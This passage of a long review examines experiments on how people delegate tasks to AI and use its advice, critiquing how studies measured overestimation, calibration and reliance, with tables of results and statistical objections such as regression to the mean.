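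The last 146 people also classified all 100 photographs alone. Fügener and colleagues later used these answers to calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided which photographs to delegate. For each photograph, the calculation used the AI's answer if the score of its top class was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's answer otherwise.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
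|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Person can delegate to AI | 74.0% |
| AI can delegate to person | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the photographs | 89.9% |

The last row counts a photograph as right if either the person or the AI got it right, so it shows how much each could have gained from the other. On average, people working alone got 28.3 photographs wrong, and the AI got 18.2 of those right. People who could delegate got only about 2.4 more right than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. People's help could have raised the AI's score by at most 12.9 photographs, and it raised it by 10. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

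The average person with the button also did worse than the AI alone, and would have earned more by pressing it 100 times.

The 87% figure comes from a simulation, and no participant worked through only the photographs that were difficult for the AI. Such a set might be more interesting or more tiring than the full one. The exact threshold makes little difference, since accuracy stayed above 84% for every threshold from 0.65 to 0.81.

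### Why "delegate when uncertain" failed in human hands

The AI followed a version of a simple rule, which is to delegate a task unless you are certain of the answer. Delegating a task you would get wrong cannot make the result worse, however poor the other party is, so the rule requires people to know when they would be wrong but not which tasks the other party does well. People who are merely unsure can lower their accuracy by delegating, as when someone with a 60% chance of being right hands the task to an AI with a 50% chance.

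Fügener and colleagues call the ability to assess one's own capabilities "metaknowledge". The term covers both assessing oneself accurately and telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Their experiments mainly concern the latter.

The AI's scores were good in both respects. They averaged 0.769, close to its actual accuracy of 77 out of 100 photographs. They must also have separated its right answers from its wrong ones, because handing photographs at random to less accurate people would have lowered its result.

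The researchers measured each photograph's difficulty by the share of people working alone who classified it correctly. Among the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people got right, participants sensibly delegated the easier ones less often. The fitted delegation rate falls from about 18% for photographs that 70% of people got right to about 2% for those that everyone got right. Among the 41 harder photographs, the rate stays at about 17% to 19%, whether a fifth or two-thirds of people could classify them.

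There were three possible explanations. People might not have thought of a good rule, been unwilling to use the AI, or been unable to tell which photographs they would get wrong. The second experiment tested these explanations with 453 new participants, who all rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. Another was advised to keep only the photographs they rated 4 and hand the rest to the AI. For a third group, the computer applied that rule automatically.

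| Group | Participants | Photographs handed over | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule largely followed it. They handed over more than twice as many photographs as the free-choice group, and about as many as the computer did when it enforced the rule. But explaining the rule raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was barely statistically significant. Neither group did reliably better than the AI alone.

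These figures are the best evidence that the problem was discrimination. People working alone in the first experiment got about 28 photographs wrong, and those who learned the rule handed over about 34, enough to cover all their mistakes. They would have come close to 90% accuracy if they had picked the right photographs, so their main problem was now which photographs they delegated rather than how many. When the computer enforced the rule, participants contributed only their classifications and certainty ratings, and the result was still only about as good as the AI's.

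Their ratings did track their accuracy, however. In the free-choice group, people were right about 43% of the photographs they kept with a rating of 1, 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, it made sense to keep only the 4s. But participants under enforcement gave a 4 to about two-thirds of the photographs. If they were also wrong on 13% of these, they kept almost nine mistakes per 100 photographs that the AI could not correct.

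Delegation also raised accuracy less than the AI's overall accuracy would suggest, because people and the AI often got the same photographs wrong. The accuracies in the first experiment imply that the AI was right on about 82% of the photographs that a person got right, but on only 64% of those that a person got wrong. People who delegated exactly the photographs they would have got wrong would still have reached 89.9% accuracy, so this overlap does not explain why actual accuracy was so much lower.

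Certainty ratings split the same way as delegation rates. In the free-choice group, average certainty rose from about 2.9 to 3.9 across the easier photographs but stayed between about 2.7 and 2.9 across the harder ones. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people mistook many hard photographs for easy ones, so they kept them and got them wrong.

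A weakness of this comparison is that it defines difficulty by the average participant. A dog breeder can be certain and right about a breed that most people get wrong, so the flat line doesn't prove that an individual's certainty was useless on hard photographs.

*Know Thyself* (Taudien, Walzner and colleagues, 2024), a small exploratory study by some of the same researchers, suggests that discrimination matters more for people who are better at the task. It measured how efficiently 51 people's confidence used the information behind their answers, and found that higher performers needed greater efficiency to improve with AI advice. This makes sense, because weak performers can gain by following a better AI on nearly everything, while people who are about as good as the AI gain only if they pick the right cases in which to follow it.

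### Dislike of algorithms and overestimation

People might also have delegated badly because they disliked relying on a machine. Earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than they do in a person who makes mistakes, a reaction the researchers called algorithm aversion. That particular reaction could not occur in the two main experiments, because participants never saw the AI's mistakes while delegating.

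Fügener and colleagues give two further reasons for ruling out a general dislike. In all three groups of the second experiment, the less certain people were about a photograph, the more often they delegated it. People who received the rule as advice also delegated about as often as those who had to follow it.

Dislike was therefore not the main obstacle, but some people were probably still reluctant to delegate. Half of the free-choice group handed over no more than eight photographs, and a quarter handed over at most one. Participants under enforcement also gave easy photographs higher certainty ratings than the other groups did. The researchers suggest that some may have reported a 4 to stop the computer from taking the photograph. People also differed in ways the averages do not show. *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI* (Fuegener, Grahl and colleagues,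 2021) reports a related laboratory experiment that found four types of delegator, who differed in performance, how often they delegated and how accurately they assessed themselves.

The photograph experiments provide less evidence of general overestimation. Participants did estimate their total score at the end, and earned a dollar if they came within five photographs of it, but the paper's argument relies on their ratings of single photographs. A rating of 3 out of 4 does not correspond to any particular probability, so subtracting accuracy from it does not measure overconfidence. The free-choice group handed over 13 photographs, although people typically get 28 wrong. This could be because they overestimated themselves or because they preferred to do the work.

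Being less confident about every image would probably not have helped people much either. They would have delegated more, as they did under the rule, and the rule barely raised their accuracy.

### Feedback and blurrier photographs

In 2021 the researchers tested whether people learn to delegate better from seeing their results. All 289 new participants could delegate photographs to the AI, and about half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. This feedback made almost no difference. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without it, and participants delegated 12.4% and 12.0% of the photographs, respectively. Their certainty still did not follow difficulty among the harder photographs. In another experiment, described in the 2019 version of the paper, feedback also increased neither delegation nor performance.

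The 2021 result is weak evidence that feedback doesn't work. Participants were about 20 points less accurate than those in the earlier experiments, which the researchers attribute to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. People who barely look at the photographs are unlikely to learn from feedback. This group also had a simpler problem than not knowing which photographs to hand over. Half of them handed over at most one, even though the AI was more than 20 points more accurate than they were. This kind of feedback shows people the answers but not how far off their confidence is. An experiment with income predictions, discussed later, tried to correct people's confidence directly.

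In another 2021 check, Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the photographs to test whether the AI's scores were useful only for the kind of photographs it was trained on. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people alone got 48.1% right. People who could delegate handed over 7.6% of the photographs and got 51.2% right, but their advantage over people working alone could again be due to chance. In the simulation, an AI that delegated whenever its score was below 0.50 reached about 63%. The researchers found this threshold by trying many, but it is close to average human accuracy, which they had used to set the threshold the first time. With almost any other threshold, the delegating AI would still have been more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

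### Can explanations teach people their own limits?

If feedback does not show people which cases they will get wrong, an explanation of how the AI makes its predictions might. Someone who learns that the AI gives weight to a factor they had ignored may begin to doubt their own method. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested this with professionals. A random half of the participants saw charts of how each piece of information affected the AI's predictions on average, along with three worked examples. The others saw the AI's predictions for three examples but no explanation. Nobody received feedback until the end.

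In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the asking prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the true price. Before deciding which apartments to hand to the AI, the agents estimated what share they would get right. They then predicted all four prices themselves, including those they had delegated. This let the researchers compare the agents' self-assessments with their unaided accuracy, without AI use distorting either measure.

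Agents without the explanation expected to get 54.2% right and got 10.8% right, so they overestimated themselves by 43.3 points. Agents with the explanation expected 43.7% and got 14.4%, so they overestimated themselves by 29.3 points. The improvement came from lower expectations, since the difference in accuracy could be chance. The explanation did not reliably change their beliefs about the AI's accuracy either.

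Agents who had seen the explanation handed 54% of the apartments over to the AI instead of 41%. The average error of the final prices, some predicted by the agents and some by the AI, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. But the AI alone would have been off by about €114,000, so even the agents who had seen the explanation would have done better to delegate everything.

Von Zahn and colleagues tested whether the agents had simply learned from the charts how to price apartments. They had each agent decide about one of the four apartments before seeing any information about it. Learning to price apartments should have improved the agents' predictions for these apartments too, but the predictions did not improve. Each agent made only one such decision, so a modest learning effect could have gone unnoticed.

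It is less certain that the change in self-assessment caused the better delegation. The researchers estimated that it accounted for about 23% of the rise in delegation. The explanation also increased the agents' trust in the AI, which accounted for about 31% of the rise but did not explain why their choices became more effective. These percentages depend on the statistical model because the experiment randomized who saw the explanation, but not whose self-assessment fell.

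The second experiment also measured confidence in single cases. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance and excluded those who were inattentive, leaving 152. For each of 30 loans, participants predicted whether the borrower had repaid it. The explanation reduced overestimation from 11.8 points to 4.2, raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%, and raised final accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%.

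To study discrimination, the researchers sorted the loans by how well a separate group had predicted them without help.

| Loans | Accuracy of the separate group | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easy | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

Without the explanation, participants were only 2.3 points more confident about the easy loans than about the hard ones, although the separate group had been 34 points more accurate on them. The explanation widened the gap in confidence to 5.2 points, so participants became slightly better at telling easy loans from hard ones. But their confidence also fell on the easy loans, where it had already been too low. The explanation therefore worked mostly by lowering confidence overall, which helps people who overestimate their accuracy and could harm people who underestimate it.

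Confidence fell mainly among participants who said the AI's approach was unlike their own. This fits the idea that disagreeing with the AI's reasoning prompts doubt, but the grouping depended on participants' own answers, so this group may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Information about the task and about the AI

Good delegation also depends on knowing where the AI is weak. Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues studied whether people delegate better when they know more about where an AI makes errors (*Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, 2022). Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues compared this kind of information with information about the task (*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025).

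In one experiment, 240 Americans each saw 12 cases giving a person's age, education, occupation and working hours. For each case, they could predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year or delegate the prediction to an AI. One group received no extra information. Another could look up how many people with a given characteristic, such as a master's degree, earned more than $50,000. A third could look up how often the AI was right about people with that characteristic, and a fourth had both kinds of information. Participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case before deciding whether to delegate it. Later they classified all 12 cases themselves.

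Accuracy clearly improved only when people had both kinds of information, which raised the accuracy of the final answers by 7.2 points over the group with no information. Task information alone added 1.7 points and AI information alone added 2.5, but both of these differences could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need both to delegate well, because task information helps them judge themselves and AI information helps them judge the AI.

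More delegation cannot account for the whole gain. The group with both kinds of information handed over only about 0.7 more cases out of 12 than the group with none. Even if all of those cases had changed from wrong to right, accuracy would have risen by less than six percentage points. People may also have predicted better in the cases they kept, because they could learn the task from figures on who earns what. With both kinds of information, people and the AI together still did not beat the better of the two working alone.

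The ratings are also evidence about the assumption that people compare their own accuracy with the AI's. Von Zahn and colleagues argue that people mainly ask themselves whether they can do the task, without weighing their ability against the AI's. In the analysis by Spitzer and colleagues, the odds that people delegated a case fell by about 60% when they rated their own suitability ten points higher, and roughly doubled when they rated the AI's suitability ten points higher. These are correlations, and giving both ratings just before deciding may have prompted people to make a comparison they would not otherwise have made.

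## Logic questions with AI advice: do people who overrate their score reject good advice?

In the delegation experiments, people handed over a task without seeing what the AI would answer. He et al. showed participants the AI's answer and then let them keep or change their own, so they could count how often each person rejected correct advice. Their experiment is the best-known direct evidence that people who overrate their score reject good advice more than others do. The difference was large, but the way they measured overestimation could have produced much of it.

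### Sixteen questions and a chance to switch

The questions came from ReClor, a public collection of hard logical-reasoning questions. In one, a physician observes that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in the physician's country than in two others of similar size, although ulcers have the same causes in all three. The physician concludes that people there get fewer ulcers. Participants had to pick the statement that most strengthens this argument. The right answer is that someone with an ulcer is just as likely to get a prescription in the physician's country as in the other two, because this rules out many ulcers there going untreated.

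He and colleagues recruited 314 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 65 who failed an attention check. The remaining 249 earned £2.50 plus ten pence for every correct answer. Each person answered a batch of six questions, then four more, then another batch of six. The AI's advice was right on four questions in each batch of six and on two of the middle four. The researchers matched the two batches of six for difficulty using a pilot in which only six people passed the attention checks. But they also randomized which batch came first, so any difference between the batches should average out.

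The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, varying two things independently to create four groups of 62 or 63 people. Half the participants received a tutorial on the four middle questions. It showed them the correct answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, explained why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Half of each of these groups saw an explanation with each piece of advice, which highlighted the five passages that had carried the most weight in a language model trained on such questions. The highlights made no detectable difference to how people used the advice, and only 28% of those who saw them rated them clearly helpful.

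After each batch of six, participants in this experiment estimated their final score with AI. Those whose estimate was too high counted as overestimators, those whose estimate was too low as underestimators, and those who got it exactly right as accurate. The researchers didn't ask people how well they thought they would have done alone.

They measured the use of advice by how often people switched and by the two reliance rates introduced earlier:

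Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's

Relative AI reliance = good advice accepted / (good advice accepted + under-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = bad advice rejected / (bad advice rejected + over-reliance)

Suppose someone disagrees with the AI on four questions. The AI is right on three of them, and the person switches to its answer on one of those three. The person is right on the fourth and keeps their answer. The switch fraction is 1/4, relative AI reliance is 1/3 and relative self-reliance is 1. Since each question had four options, a person and the AI could also disagree and both be wrong. Such a question counts towards the switch fraction but not the other two rates.

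### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

The main results come from the first batch, before anyone had seen the tutorial. In that batch, 101 of the 249 participants overestimated their score.

| Average in the first batch | Underestimators | Accurate self-assessors | Overestimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Good advice accepted (relative AI reliance) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
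| Bad advice rejected (relative self-reliance) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Overestimators switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, and accurate self-assessors in 53%. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, overestimators accepted its answer 27% of the time and accurate self-assessors 58%. He et al. had predicted that overestimators would rely less on the AI, and concluded that the data supported this prediction.

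The rest of the table fits the hypothesis badly. Underestimators rejected bad advice more often than anyone else, although the hypothesis predicts that they would give up right answers too easily. They were also the only group more accurate than the AI, whose accuracy was 0.67. He and colleagues point out that the people who judged their scores correctly did not use the advice best, and suggest that the relationship is not simply linear.

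The overestimators' response to bad advice is even harder to explain. People who think too highly of their own answers should keep them whether they are right or wrong, so they should reject good advice too often but be unusually good at rejecting bad advice. The overestimators did poorly at both. When they had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own at a rate of 0.27. This figure is noisy because the AI was wrong on only two questions per batch, so each participant had at most two chances to reject bad advice, and those who started wrong on both questions had none. But the difference between 0.27 and 0.67 is large, and overconfidence should have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

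Low skill at the task is one possible cause of both the poor use of advice and the overestimation. A person who cannot follow the argument about ulcers will often start with a wrong answer and will also struggle to tell whether the AI's answer is better. That person will end with a low score, and people with low scores have more room to overestimate.

He and colleagues also sorted participants by final score, as in the Dunning–Kruger studies. Of the 63 people in the lowest-scoring group, 46 overestimated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 in the highest-scoring group. The lowest scorers accepted good advice at a rate of 0.21 and the highest scorers at 0.64. The lowest scorers spent slightly longer on the study (34 minutes on average, compared with 30), so they don't seem to have rushed. He and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that the Dunning–Kruger effect reduces reliance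 on AI. But accepting good advice raises the final score, so the highest-scoring group will almost inevitably contain people who accepted it.

### How using advice changes who counts as an overestimator

The same problem affects the main result. The example of the two imaginary participants in the first section showed that accepting good advice can be enough to make a person count as accurate rather than as an overestimator. Could this produce a difference as large as the one in the data?

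In a hypothetical example, twelve people each get two questions right alone. The AI gets those two right, plus two more that they got wrong. They toss a coin for each of these two useful suggestions to decide whether to accept it. On average, three people accept neither and score two, six accept one and score three, and three accept both and score four. People's estimates of their scores are unrelated to how much advice they accept or how well they do, so in each of these groups a third estimate two, a third estimate three and a third estimate four.

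| Estimate | Accepts neither, scores 2 | Accepts one, scores 3 | Accepts both, scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 accurate | 2 underestimate | 1 underestimates |
| 3 | 1 overestimates | 2 accurate | 1 underestimates |
| 4 | 1 overestimates | 2 overestimate | 1 accurate |

In the example, the four overestimators accepted two of eight useful suggestions, a rate of 0.25. The four accurate people accepted four of eight, or 0.50, and the four underestimators accepted six of eight, or 0.75. The rates in the study were 0.27, 0.58 and 0.65. All twelve people in the example were equally good at the task, and their opinions of themselves did not affect how they used the advice.

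The close match is partly luck, since different estimates or a different acceptance rate would change the numbers. Real participants also have some idea of how they did. If those who accepted good advice raised their estimates by as much as their scores rose, the three rates in the example would be equal. Participants probably fell somewhere between these two cases. The example shows only that the measure can create a difference as large as the one He and colleagues found, even when self-assessment has no effect on behaviour.

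The built-in correlation also explains the results that the hypothesis does not. Rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice both raise the final score, which makes a person less likely to count as an overestimator. Overestimators should therefore do badly on both measures and underestimators should do well on both, as they did. The correlation can also explain overestimators' lower switch fraction. The AI was right on two-thirds of the questions and participants were right less often, so switching to the AI's answer usually raised the score.

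This objection is inferred from the published design and averages, and an analysis of the individual answers could show that it matters less than it seems to. Martin avoided a similar overlap by measuring radiologists' ability on one set of cases and their improvement on another, but does not discuss the experiment with logic questions.

### The tutorial and the return to the average

Testing a tutorial that corrects people's self-assessments could provide evidence about cause, unlike comparing overestimators with everyone else. He and colleagues looked at the 87 participants who had received the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, of whom 37 were underestimators and 50 were overestimators. Their average error, in either direction, fell from 1.67 questions in the first batch to 1.14 in the second. The researchers concluded that the tutorial was highly effective at improving self-assessment.

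Some of this improvement would have happened without a tutorial. The two tutorial groups had 124 members, but the analysis left out the 37 who had estimated their first score exactly. Those people could only stay the same or get worse, while the remaining 87 had all started with an error of at least one question. Counting the 37 as having an error of zero, the average error of all 124 people in the first batch was about 1.17. If people's errors in one batch were unrelated to their errors in the next, the 87 would average about 1.17 in the second batch without a tutorial. They actually averaged 1.14. Some people probably do misjudge themselves more than others from one batch to the next, so the tutorial may have contributed to the drop, but the drop alone is not evidence that it did.

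The use of advice changed in opposite directions in the two groups.

| Average | Underestimators, first batch | Underestimators, second batch | Overestimators, first batch | Overestimators, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Switch fraction | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Good advice accepted | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Bad advice rejected | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

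The underestimators did much worse after the tutorial. The overestimators did somewhat better, but none of their gains were statistically significant. The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05 because they were testing four hypotheses. He and colleagues say the results partly support the idea that correcting self-assessment improves the use of advice, but they warn that the tutorial may harm people who underestimate themselves.

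Regression to the mean predicts both changes in accuracy. Average accuracy across all participants and both batches was 0.57. The underestimators had unusually high scores in the first batch and fell to 0.55 in the second, while the overestimators had unusually low scores and rose to 0.51.

How far scores should return to the average depends on how much luck affects them, and luck has a large effect on a score out of six. If every participant had the same 57% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give their accuracy over twelve questions a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with the actual 0.16. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck, because some questions were harder than others, but lasting differences between people evidently made up a small part of the variation. Somebody who scored five out of six in the first batch was therefore only slightly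 more likely than anyone else to score well in the second.

He and colleagues offer two other explanations for the underestimators' decline. These participants may have learned from the tutorial that they were better than they had thought, and concluded that they were better than the AI. Or they may have lost faith in the AI after watching it make mistakes, which is the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described. The second explanation is somewhat plausible, because the AI got only half of the tutorial questions right and so seemed less accurate than it was in the main batches.

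Either change should have made people switch less, but the underestimators' switch fraction hardly changed, from 0.47 before the tutorial to 0.48 after it. Their final answers agreed with the AI 68% of the time before and 70% after. Distrusting the AI or feeling superior to it should also have made them better at rejecting its bad advice, but they became much worse at this, falling from 0.72 to 0.30. Participants' average trust in the AI stayed about the same, at 3.00 on a five-point scale before the tutorial and 3.02 after.

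The underestimators thus switched about as often as before, but on the wrong questions, as we would expect if some of their good choices in the first batch had been lucky. Regression doesn't predict that they would end up worse at rejecting bad advice than the overestimators (0.30 against 0.52), because it should narrow the gap between two groups without reversing it. Each person had at most two chances to reject bad advice, so the reversal could easily be noise. If it is real, neither explanation from He and colleagues accounts for it, because both predict a change in the opposite direction.

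### A correlation of −0.77

To link the tutorial's two effects, He and colleagues compared the change in each person's self-assessment with the change in their accuracy. Among the 50 overestimators the correlation was −0.77, so people whose overestimation shrank more tended to gain more accuracy. They squared the correlation and wrote that better self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of the improvement in accuracy.

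However, both measures depend on the score: in the paper, self-assessment is the estimate minus the score, and accuracy is the score divided by six. Someone who estimates four correct answers both times, but improves from two to four, eliminates an overestimation of two just by scoring higher, without learning anything about themselves.

As the previous discussion of random guesses showed, two unrelated and equally variable quantities produce a correlation of −0.71 when one subtracts the second from the first and compares the result with the second. Changes in estimates and changes in scores work in the same way. Pure noise would therefore "account for" half of the improvement, since −0.71 squared is 0.50. To get from −0.71 to −0.77, the estimates need only vary a little less than the scores. If *k* is the standard deviation of the changes in estimates divided by that of the changes in scores,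 and the two are unrelated, the correlation is

−1/√(1 + *k*²),

which equals −0.77 when *k* is about 0.83. People who give much the same estimate each time would easily produce such a ratio. The benchmark is rough, because He and colleagues correlated ranks and included only people who had overestimated the first time, but it shows that −0.77 is not a surprising result.

Among the underestimators, the correlation was −0.51. If changes in estimates and changes in scores are equally variable, the formula gives this value when their correlation is about 0.48. These participants may therefore have had some sense of whether they did better or worse on their second batch than on their first.

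Among overestimators, the other correlations were weaker for measures that depend less directly on the final score: −0.75 for accuracy on questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed, −0.57 for accepting good advice and −0.36 for rejecting bad advice. The −0.57 correlation looks more relevant to the hypothesis because accepting good advice reflects what people did with the AI. But each piece of good advice a person accepts also adds one to their score and takes one off their overestimation.

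### The comparison with people who had no tutorial

Comparison with participants who did not get the tutorial could separate its effect from regression to the mean. These participants answered the same questions in the same order of stages, and they too were overestimators, underestimators or accurate in the first batch. The tutorial probably caused the underestimators' fall from about 0.73 to 0.55 if underestimators without it stayed near 0.73, but not if they fell by the same amount.

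He and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their before-and-after analysis used only the tutorial groups, and they compared people with and without the tutorial only as whole groups, on the second batch. The tutorial made no significant difference to any measure in that second comparison. The results closest to significance were for accepting good advice (*p* = 0.031) and the switch fraction (*p* = 0.050). The researchers suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, and that these effects cancelled out. This is possible, but if both changes were regression to the mean, the tutorial had no such effects on either group.

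*User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2025) makes the experiment's data and the programs that tested each hypothesis freely available, so other researchers can now check how the tutorial affected overestimators and underestimators separately. The most useful analysis would be to subtract the change among overestimators without the tutorial from the change among overestimators with it, then do the same for underestimators. This would give a fair estimate of the effect on each group because the researchers assigned the tutorial at random and classified people before it began. However, each of the four conditions has only roughly 15 to 30 people of each kind, so only a large effect would be clear.

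Testing whether overestimation reduces reliance in the first place would be harder with the same data. Researchers could classify people by their first batch and measure their reliance in the second, so that luck on a single set of questions wouldn't affect both measures. But a person who habitually ignores advice would still have a low final score in the first batch, count as an overestimator for that reason, and go on ignoring advice in the second. If the files include everyone's first answers, researchers could calculate unaided scores and compare people of equal skill who made different estimates. Even then, people made those estimates after seeing the advice, and they were estimating their final scores rather than their unaided ones.

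Even if the tutorial turned out to work, that would not show that self-assessment was the cause, because the tutorial also taught participants how to solve logic questions and gave them four examples of how reliable the AI was.

### When people underrate the AI

He and colleagues did not ask participants in the 2023 experiment how many questions they thought the AI had got right, so underrating the AI could also explain why people turned down good advice. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) measured what participants believed about both their own scores and the AI's. They had 234 people read two batches of ten hotel reviews and decide whether each review was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, participants again answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch, but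 nobody told the participants this.

After the first batch, participants thought on average that the AI had got 5.8 of the ten reviews right and that they had got 6.6 right with its help. Their final accuracy over both batches was 64%, so as a group they judged their own results almost perfectly, but they underrated the AI by more than two reviews out of ten. They switched in only 31% of disagreements.

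Under the decision rule described earlier, these participants would have kept their own answers even if they had known they got 6.4 right, because they thought the AI got only 5.8. Telling such people their own scores would not help, but telling them the AI's score might. The comparison is not exact, because the estimates again referred to scores reached with the AI, not without it.

The people with the lowest final scores underrated the AI the most.

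| Final score in the first batch | AI's score as participants estimated it | AI's actual score | Own final score as participants estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 4.7 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Middle half | 5.8 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Top quarter | 6.9 | 8 | 7.3 |

He and colleagues suggest that underrating the AI may be the main cause of under-reliance in this experiment. They add that it is too early to say whether this contributes to the Dunning–Kruger effect when people work with AI.

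The table has the same weakness as the logic questions, because it sorts people by a score that depends on how they used the advice. A person who thinks the AI is poor will ignore advice that is right 80% of the time and end up in the bottom quarter because of that belief.

Underrating the AI and overrating oneself are also hard to separate when people never learn the right answers, because the easiest way for them to judge the AI is by how often it agrees with them. Suppose the AI gets 80% of reviews right and its errors are unrelated to the person's. Each review has only two possible answers, so the person and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Someone who gets 80% right alone will agree with the AI on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of reviews, and someone who is only guessing will agree with it on 50%. If both people treat their own answers as correct, the first will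 conclude that the AI gets about 6.8 out of ten right, and the guesser will conclude that it gets 5.

These figures are close to the estimates that the top and bottom quarters gave, although the unaided accuracies in the example are invented. If people judge the AI this way, low scorers underrate it because they trust their own wrong answers. A low opinion of the AI would then be both a rival explanation for under-reliance and one way that overrating oneself leads to it. An experimenter can break the link between overrating oneself and underrating the AI by telling participants how accurate the AI is.

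The 2024 experiment was mainly meant to test whether practice at finding the AI's mistakes would help people judge it. Between the two batches, about three-quarters of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. The AI had highlighted the words that influenced its answer, and participants corrected the highlights and said whether the answer was right. They then received feedback on both. One group saw the AI's worst work first, another saw its best first, and a third saw the reviews in random order. The remaining participants classified the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

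Debugging did not improve estimates of the AI's accuracy. Participants who had done it became slightly less accurate (from 0.67 to 0.63) and accepted good advice less often (0.30 instead of 0.38). The drop in acceptance was largest, from 0.43 to 0.29, among those who had seen the AI's worst work first, and the researchers suspect that a bad first impression did lasting damage. As in the 2023 tutorial, the AI was wrong on half of the training questions, so it looked much less reliable than it was in the main task.

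In this experiment the researchers also compared the changes with those in the group that did no debugging, and found no significant difference. The decline after debugging could therefore have other causes, such as tiredness, since the average participant spent 51 minutes on the study.

### Later tests with separate measures

The 2023 result has since been cited as an established finding. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, says it demonstrates that people who overestimate their competence discount advice they should have accepted, but doesn't mention that the final score is used to calculate both measures. Koch combines the result with other studies into a theory that AI weakens the links between how good people's work looks, how much they understand and how good they think they are. The theory predicts that people will rely on AI both too much and too little, and the logic experiment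 is its main evidence for too little. Koch does acknowledge that most of the direct evidence comes from a few kinds of task, and calls for replications in programming, writing, medicine and office work.

The nearest follow-ups from 2025 and 2026 are not direct replications, because they use different tasks and measures. The photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, published in *Management Science* in 2026, comes close to testing the same idea without the overlap. It compares people's confidence with their accuracy on photographs they judged without help. This shows how far they overrate or underrate their unaided accuracy, which the logic experiment could not measure.

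People who were bad at judging ages and knew it gained the most from AI. People of low ability also misjudged themselves by more, which kept many of them from benefiting fully. Caplin and colleagues calculated that if everybody's confidence had matched their accuracy, AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much as it did. They projected this from differences between people, assuming that someone whose confidence was corrected would behave like someone whose confidence had always been right. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*, a notice from the journal's publisher, makes the same assumption when it advises employers to start by helping staff understand their strengths and weaknesses.

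Both this study and Martin's analysis of radiologists mainly use the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy and ignore its direction, so a radiologist who is five points too confident gets the same score as one who is five points too modest. The claim that people who overrate their accuracy reject good advice depends on direction, which Martin's supplementary results include in one version of the analysis. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were more confident relative to their accuracy improved less with AI, by 0.34 percentage points for each standard deviation. This fits the claim, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

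## Income predictions: what changes when people's confidence is corrected

He and colleagues used their tutorial to correct people's estimates of their score on a whole batch of logic questions. But people accept or reject advice one answer at a time, so Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence in each answer. In three studies, participants read a stranger's profile and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who had received feedback on their confidence did better with an AI than those who had not, but they had also done better before they saw its advice.

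### Twenty profiles and a well-calibrated AI

The profiles came from a public set of income records and gave eight facts about each person: age, years of education, type of employer, occupation, marital status, race, gender and weekly working hours. The AI was a simple statistical model that had learned from other people in the same records. When participants worked with it, they followed the usual two-step procedure and set a slider between 50% and 100% to show how sure they were of their first answer. (Nobody needs a number below 50%, because someone who thinks an answer is probably wrong can pick the other one.)

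Ma and colleagues chose 20 profiles on which the AI's confidence was well calibrated. The AI got six right out of the ten where its confidence averaged 60%, and nine right out of the ten where its confidence averaged 90%, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

To measure the participants' calibration, the researchers used expected calibration error. One sorts a person's answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

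calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

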